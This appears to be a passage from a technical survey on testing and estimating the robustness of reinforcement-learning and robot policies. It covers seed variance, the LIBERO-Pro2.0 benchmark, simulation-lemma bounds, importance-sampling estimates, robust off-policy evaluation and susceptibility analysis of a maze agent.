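Xie and colleagues note that these tests overestimate worst-case performance, because a trained adversary may miss the most damaging choices. This may have happened with AT50. On the training versions, patients averaged 19.04 months without progression when the disease varied at random and 19.13 months when an adversary controlled a tenth of the months. An ideal adversary could not raise the average, because it could always choose at random too. The difference is small enough to be noise, but checking for such reversals can reveal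 a weak adversary.

### When training seeds differ more than methods

The same training method can produce a different policy with each random seed. Xie and colleagues trained the ordinary treatment policy three times, and all three versions reached 50.3 or 50.4 months in the original model. Against adversaries that controlled every month, they reached 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months. The best version outperformed one of the policies trained against a weaker adversary, as that policy reached only 20.4 months. Some of the spread may come from the adversaries, since each policy faced a different one.

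These figures are for the training versions of the disease. If results vary about as much across seeds on the held-out versions, three seeds per method are too few to establish the robust policy's 2.7-month lead there.

The hopper results from Zouitine and colleagues have the same problem, even with ten seeds per method. M2TD3's lowest return was 29 points higher than domain randomization's, but the standard deviations across seeds were 132 and 167, so the gap is less than half its standard error of 67. A gap of this size would need about 220 seeds per method to reach two standard errors. But domain randomization's lead of 495 points in average return is more than four standard errors, so ten seeds are enough to establish it.

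An engineer who has already chosen a policy needs to test only that one, because the spread between training seeds matters for judging a training method. But if the engineer trained ten policies and kept the one with the best test score, that score is probably too high. Testing the chosen policy again in new environments gives a fairer estimate.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models can also pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure. The standard LIBERO tasks closely resemble the models' training data, so a model can succeed by repeating familiar movements. Two extensions of LIBERO tested for this. LIBERO-PRO (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and showed that models relied on memorised behaviour. LIBERO-Plus applied changes of increasing difficulty. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 22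 types of change before the robot starts and adds 20 that occur while it is working, such as moving the target object or blocking the arm's path. It does not vary mass or friction.

The benchmark compares 17 models on eight tasks. The table shows success rates for four of them. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are among the models that use learned predictions of how the scene will change.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
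|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Success on the original tasks did not predict robustness. FastWAM beat π0.5 on them but did worse under both kinds of change. Training OpenVLA-OFT on the changes in another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, did not help. That version scored 59.2% and 63.8% on the two kinds of change, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for a version trained only on the original tasks.

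Rewording the instruction had little effect, but this may not mean that the models understood it, since rewording would not affect a model that ignores its instructions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that models made nearly the same movements when meaningless text replaced the instruction.

To find out whether models use what they see after a change, the researchers froze the camera image just before the change in some runs. The freeze lasted for an eighth of the decision steps that the model normally needed for the task. The table gives success rates with live and frozen images:

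| Change during the run | π0.5, live | π0.5, frozen | Cosmos Policy, live | Cosmos Policy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 50.4% | 41.3% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Robot drops the object | 65.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 3.8% |
| Obstacle blocks the path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

The models needed live images after a drop, but four of the five tested did better when they could not see a new obstacle. The unfamiliar image may have disrupted their movements more than the obstacle did. LingBot-VA succeeded in 92.5% of the obstacle tasks, so they were solvable. Fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations of other tasks that included such changes raised its success rate with obstacles from 19.8% to 96.3%, averaged over obstacles present from the start and those that appeared during the run.

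The benchmark's tests of combined changes are harder to trust. Five models succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs with a tighter opening for the object, and in 87% to 99% with a new object colour. With both changes, they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. A new colour should not make an object harder to fit through an opening, so most of the combined scenes may have been impossible. Human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks, but each had only one change.

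Another combination had the opposite problem. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put its load, the same five models succeeded in 15% to 21% of runs. When the robot's joints were also suddenly displaced, their success rate rose to between 60% and 81%. An extra disturbance should not make a task so much easier, so the blockage may not have worked as intended in the combined test. Before counting a failure against a policy, an engineer should confirm that the change took effect and that some policy or person can still complete the task.

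## Estimating the effect of a change without running it

Direct tests run the policy in each altered environment. When that is impossible or too risky, for instance because the new floor does not exist yet or a fall would wreck the robot, the engineer can try to estimate the effect of a change from a simulator or old recordings.

An estimate can address either how the finished policy, with its weights unchanged, would perform in the changed environment or how the policy would have turned out if training had been different. Answering the first question does not answer the second. For example, a hopper trained on rough ground might earn nearly the same return on a smooth floor, even though training on that floor would have given it a different gait.

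### Bounding the change in return

The simulation lemma limits how much a frozen policy's value can change, and its proof takes only a few lines. Let P and P′ be the old and new dynamics, and V and V′ the policy's value functions under them. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and ε is again the largest difference between the two environments' probabilities for any set of next states, known as the total variation distance. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

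$$V(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V-V'],$$

where the averages are over the next state. V is never below 0 or above R/(1−γ), so moving a share ε of the probability changes its average by at most εR/(1−γ). If Δ is the largest gap between V and V′ in any state, then

$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

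Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this argument lets the two environments drift apart by a fresh ε at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much probability the two still share, which after t steps is at least (1−ε)^t. Their bound is

$$\Delta\le\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

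The table compares the two bounds for R = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Discount γ | Highest possible return | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

For long tasks, the classic bound is almost uninformative. The newer bound is half as large and is the tightest possible using only γ, ε and R, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for standing and never falls. In the changed environment, it falls with probability 0.01 at each step and earns nothing afterward. At γ = 0.99, its return drops from 100 to 50.3. Since a small change in the dynamics can nearly halve the return, a more useful estimate must account for where the change occurs.

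*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that does this by replacing ε with the average difference over the states and actions that the policy visits, though this doubles the constant. Suppose a simulator is right everywhere except on one patch of ice, where it is completely wrong, and the policy spends one step in 100,000 there. The classic bound must use ε = 1, which makes it useless. At γ = 0.99, the averaged bound is about 0.2 out of 100. The averaged bound needs visit counts from only one of the two environments, so the engineer can collect them in the simulator.

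The count applies only to the policy that produced it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a newly trained policy may learn to exploit repeatedly. They search for the policy whose return the simulator predicts least accurately, and use what that policy encounters to correct the simulator.

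Neither version helps with the simulated hopper, for which the difference is always 1. For continuous states, Dann and colleagues suggest distances that reflect how far apart the next states are. If the next states are at most δ apart, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the same proof gives a bound of γLδ/(1−γ). But L may be enormous for the hopper, because near the angle at which it falls, a tiny difference in tilt can decide the rest of the episode.

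### Reweighting old recordings

A bound gives only a range. If the engineer knows the new transition probabilities, recordings from the old environment can provide an actual estimate. Trajectories that the change makes more likely count for more, and the others count for less. With N recorded trajectories and returns $g_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{P'(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

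Statisticians call this importance sampling. In reinforcement learning, people mostly use it to evaluate a new policy in an unchanged environment. The weights then depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, because the dynamics cancel. Here the policy stays the same and the environment changes, so the action probabilities cancel and the weights depend on the old and new dynamics.

Suppose a robot slips on 10% of its steps, and a new floor would raise this to 16.7%. Each slip in a recorded trajectory multiplies that trajectory's weight by 1.67, and each safe step multiplies it by 0.926. A ten-step trajectory with two slips gets a weight of 1.5, and one with no slips gets 0.46.

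The weights average 1, but over many steps they become very uneven, and a few trajectories dominate the estimate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, measures this with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single trajectory has nearly all the weight. For the slipping robot, the squared ratio averages about 1.05 per step. If the steps are independent, the squared weight of a 100-step trajectory averages 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and 1,000 trajectories carry the information of about 8. The table shows how quickly this happens:

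| Steps per trajectory | Approximate effective sample size of 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|
| 10 | 614 |
| 50 | 87 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 200 | no more than 1 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N often makes the estimate steadier, but *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves in an example that the variance still grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that, for a task of H steps, reducing the error by a constant factor can take a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H. Both results concern changes of policy, but a long product of transition ratios behaves the same way. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

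Another option is to weight individual visits to states instead of whole trajectories. If d(s, a) is how often the policy visits a state and action in the old environment, and d′(s, a) is how often it would in the new one, each recorded reward needs only the single weight d′/d. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes methods of this type, known as marginalized importance sampling. They avoid the long product, but engineers rarely know d′/d even when they know the transition probabilities. A network has to learn it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the network.

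When the transition probabilities are also unknown, *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) estimates the ratio of their values in the test environment to those in training from samples. One network estimates how much more common each combination of state, action and next state is in the test environment than in training. Another does the same for state and action alone, and dividing the first output by the second gives the transition ratio. This requires some recordings from the test environment, but they don't have to come from the policy being evaluated.

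### Transitions that the recordings cannot contain

Reweighting changes how much recorded events count, but it cannot account for events that were never recorded. Suppose a robot never slips on the old floor and earns 1 point for every recorded step. On the new floor, it slips on 20% of steps and loses 10 points each time. The true average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points per step. Every recorded step has a weight of 0.8, so the reweighted estimate is 0.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the estimate to 1.0, which is the old floor's average.

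The average weight should be close to 1. A value of 0.8 shows that a fifth of the probability under the changed environment lies on transitions missing from the data. The effective sample size can't detect this gap, because equal weights give a perfect score whatever their average.

A related problem arises when the important events are possible but extremely rare. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of estimating the average of a standard normal variable's values above 5. Ten million ordinary draws contain about three such values, while sampling from a distribution that starts at 5 requires only a few draws. An engineer who can choose where to record data should likewise include conditions close to those being evaluated.

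In a deterministic simulator, almost any change in mass produces only new transitions, so reweighting fails completely. Adding noise makes the ratios finite, but reweighting then works only if the change is small compared with the noise. If each next state has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the change shifts it by d, the squared ratio averages exp(d²/σ²). This average reaches 1.05 when d is 22% of σ.

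### The worst case for a fixed policy

Often the engineer does not know the new dynamics but can say roughly how far they might move. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the lowest and highest values that a fixed policy could have if every transition probability may rise or fall by up to a factor Λ. The worst case has a simple formula:

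$$Q^-(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\left[\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^-(s')\big]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}\big[V^-(s')\big]\right],\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{1+\Lambda}.$$

CVaR is the average over the worst fraction τ of next states, and the right side of the formula uses only the original dynamics. In the earlier hopper example, the next state is upright (value 100) with probability 0.9 and fallen (value 0) with probability 0.1. With Λ = 2, the ordinary average is 90, and the average over the worst third is 70. The formula gives 80, which is also the ordinary average if the probability of a fall doubles to 0.2.

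These changes compound over an episode. If a robot falls with probability 0.001 per step, it survives 1,000 steps 37% of the time. With Λ = 2, it survives 14% of the time in the worst case.

Recordings of the same policy in the original environment may still be inadequate, because the policy may reach quite different states under the worst dynamics. Bennett and colleagues combine estimates of the worst-case values, the states visited in the worst case and the threshold below which a next state counts as bad. They prove that certain errors in these estimates can only widen the resulting range, so the range remains valid. But the set of dynamics they consider excludes any transition with zero probability in the original environment, so it would not cover the new slippery floor.

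Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the set of possible dynamics from one long recording, even if the policy that produced it is unknown. The set contains all dynamics within a distance ρ of the recorded frequencies, and the estimate is the evaluated policy's lowest average reward over the set. For a recording of T steps, the probability that the true average is below this estimate shrinks roughly like $e^{-\rho T}$. They prove that, for long recordings, no other estimate with this level of protection is less pessimistic.

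This distance is infinite if the candidate dynamics rule out something in the recording, but finite if they only add something new. Suppose a robot repeats one action 1,000 times without slipping. With ρ = 0.003, the set includes slip probabilities up to about 0.3%. This matches the rule that after n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is roughly 3/n. The set therefore covers what a limited recording may have missed, but a new floor that makes slips much more common would need a wider set.

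Using this set takes more computation because it links the dynamics of different states. The running time of Li and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### Choosing which new data to collect

If old recordings are not enough, the engineer may still be able to reduce the number of new runs by collecting them with a different policy. Suppose the policy being evaluated takes a gamble 1% of the time that returns 100, and otherwise returns 0. Its average return is 1, but most runs return 0, and the variance is 99. The engineer can instead run a policy that takes the gamble half the time, and multiply each gamble's return by 0.01/0.5. This keeps the average at 1 and cuts the variance to 1, so a given precision takes about a hundredth as many runs.

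Engineers can search for such a data-collecting policy in a simulator, but one that suits the simulator may give noisy estimates in the real environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, propose a method that guards against this. An adversary changes the simulated dynamics to make the estimate as noisy as possible, and the data-collecting policy adapts to reduce the noise:

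$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\;\mathrm{Var}\big[\text{estimate of the target policy's return}\big].$$

Here θ sets the data-collecting policy and ω sets the dynamics. An optional penalty keeps the dynamics close to those of the original simulator. If the simulator cannot be changed, the method reweights its trajectories by transition ratios, as above.

The researchers tested the method on an inventory problem and on random abstract environments with up to 30 states and 15 actions. When the dynamics were chosen separately to hurt each method, the new method's variance rose least. The variance of two earlier variance-reduction methods rose more than that of running the target policy. When all the methods were tested under the same altered dynamics, the new method also had lower variance than running the target policy.

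This method makes the estimate of a policy's return robust, not the policy itself. The adversary makes the return harder to estimate rather than lower, and a precise estimate may show that the policy fails. The method still requires runs in the real environment. Its convergence proof allows for a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the task, so it guarantees little for long episodes.

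### How different training would have changed the policy

None of these methods shows what the policy would have become under different training. Training again would show this directly, but it takes a lot of computing time when there are many possible changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, study a maze with 14,520 starting states, where one training run takes about four hours on a single graphics processor. Retraining once for each starting state would take more than six years on that processor.

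Their method, published in May 2026, instead examines weights close to those of the trained policy. Let w be a setting of the weights and G(w) its regret, here the gap between its average return and the best average return that the network can achieve. The method assigns each setting the probability

$$p(w)\propto e^{-n\beta G(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where φ is a bell curve centred on the trained weights and nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low regret. In the experiments nβ = 1,000, so an extra regret of 0.001 makes a setting about 37% as likely. A computer draws samples from this distribution by taking many small gradient steps with added noise.

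Now suppose the training environment changes slightly, so that the regret becomes $G_h=G+h(G_1-G)$. Here $G_1$ is the regret after the full change and h is the fraction of it applied. The susceptibility of any quantity O(w) is the rate at which its average responds:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[O]\Big|_{h=0}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(O,\;G-G_1\big).$$

The covariance appears because differentiating $e^{-n\beta G_h}$ multiplies it by $n\beta(G-G_1)$, and normalizing the probabilities subtracts the average of this factor. We can therefore reuse the same samples of w for every change, recalculating only $G_1$, without sampling from the changed distribution.

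For example, suppose half the sampled policies turn left at a junction (O = 1) and half turn right (O = 0). A change lowers the regret of the left-turning policies by 0.2 and doesn't affect the regret of the others, so the covariance is 0.05. For h = 0.001, the formula gives a rise of 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 in the share turning left, from 50% to 55%, which is almost exactly right. For h = 0.1, it gives a share of 550%, which is impossible, because the estimate is first-order and holds only for small changes.

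The change can affect the starting states, the rewards or the dynamics. Regret depends linearly on the first two, which makes them simpler to handle. It does not depend linearly on the dynamics, because a trajectory's probability is a product that includes a transition probability for every step, so $G_1-G$ must be replaced by the derivative of the regret. Changed rewards or dynamics can also leave the trained weights far from any optimum, which makes the result hard to interpret. All the experiments changed the starting states.

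### A mouse in an 11-by-11 maze

The experiments use an open 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. It is a simpler version of the maze used to study goal misgeneralization. In the main runs, the cheese is fixed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. An earlier paper by the same group, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), found that training passes through three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left at random. Then it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it can. Finally it goes straight to the cheese.

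The quantity O measures how much regret rises when the weights of one part of the network vary and the rest stay fixed. The average of O, multiplied by nβ, indicates how complex that part is. If regret is bowl-shaped, this product is half the number of independent directions in which changing the part's weights affects regret. A positive susceptibility means that making a starting state more common would make that part more complex.

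At the start of the last phase, the starting states formed two clusters. One contained the states that the corner-seeking policy had already solved, with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it or both, and the other contained the rest. Over the remaining training, the clusters moved together and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank to about a fifth of its initial size, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The method therefore detected a change that a test of the policy would miss.

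Elliott and colleagues checked whether the states the method picked out mattered for training. In the first phase, two groups of states stood out from similar ones. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the corner and the mouse starts on the left wall. The other is its mirror image, with the cheese just below the corner and the mouse on the top row. The researchers removed these states and trained about 100 new policies. As a control, they removed the equivalent states at the opposite corner instead.

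| Training states | Reached the last phase by step 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 91% |
| Control states removed | 37% | 89% |
| Flagged states removed | 18% | 67% |

The flagged states clearly helped, but an engineer might have found them without susceptibilities. In these states, a mouse that only moves up and left ends up in the corner, one square from the cheese, where a single exploratory step earns a reward. The control states do not share this feature, so the experiment does not show that high susceptibility caused the improvement. It also does not test whether the formula predicts the size of the effect.

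Another check used policies trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random. In 79% of 101 runs, the susceptibilities singled out one or two of the four compass directions, which varied from run to run. The researchers then altered the network's internal activity to mimic cheese on the opposite side of the mouse. In 76% of the 79 runs they could measure, the singled-out directions required a larger alteration, at one of the later layers, before the mouse stopped choosing to move towards the cheese. The match was incomplete, because in runs where the cheese was in the corner half the time, two directions required a larger alteration even when the susceptibilities had not singled them out. In the uniform runs, some directions also continued to require a larger alteration after the susceptibilities had stopped showing a difference.

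### From a local estimate to a new training run

The estimate describes weights near one trained policy, but a new training run may reach different weights. Among 104 runs with one group of settings, 79 passed through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it. The theory describes a probability distribution over weights, while real training follows gradients. How closely the two correspond is an open question. The theory's main results also require that an optimal policy achieve the best return every time, which excludes most environments with random outcomes.

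A susceptibility measures how a property of the weights would respond to a change in training, not how well the policy will perform once deployed. In the maze, susceptibilities shrank fivefold while the policy's return stayed about the same. An engineer who wants to know whether the mouse will find the cheese in a new maze still needs a test or one of the estimates of return.

The most direct use of these estimates would be to choose a better training distribution. The researchers tried this informally by calculating which change in starting states should alter the clusters and then training on it, but the results were not clear enough to pursue. Larger environments would take more computation to study. In the maze, a computer can calculate regret exactly for every sampled setting of the weights, but with a robot or a language model, each calculation would require running the policy many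 times.
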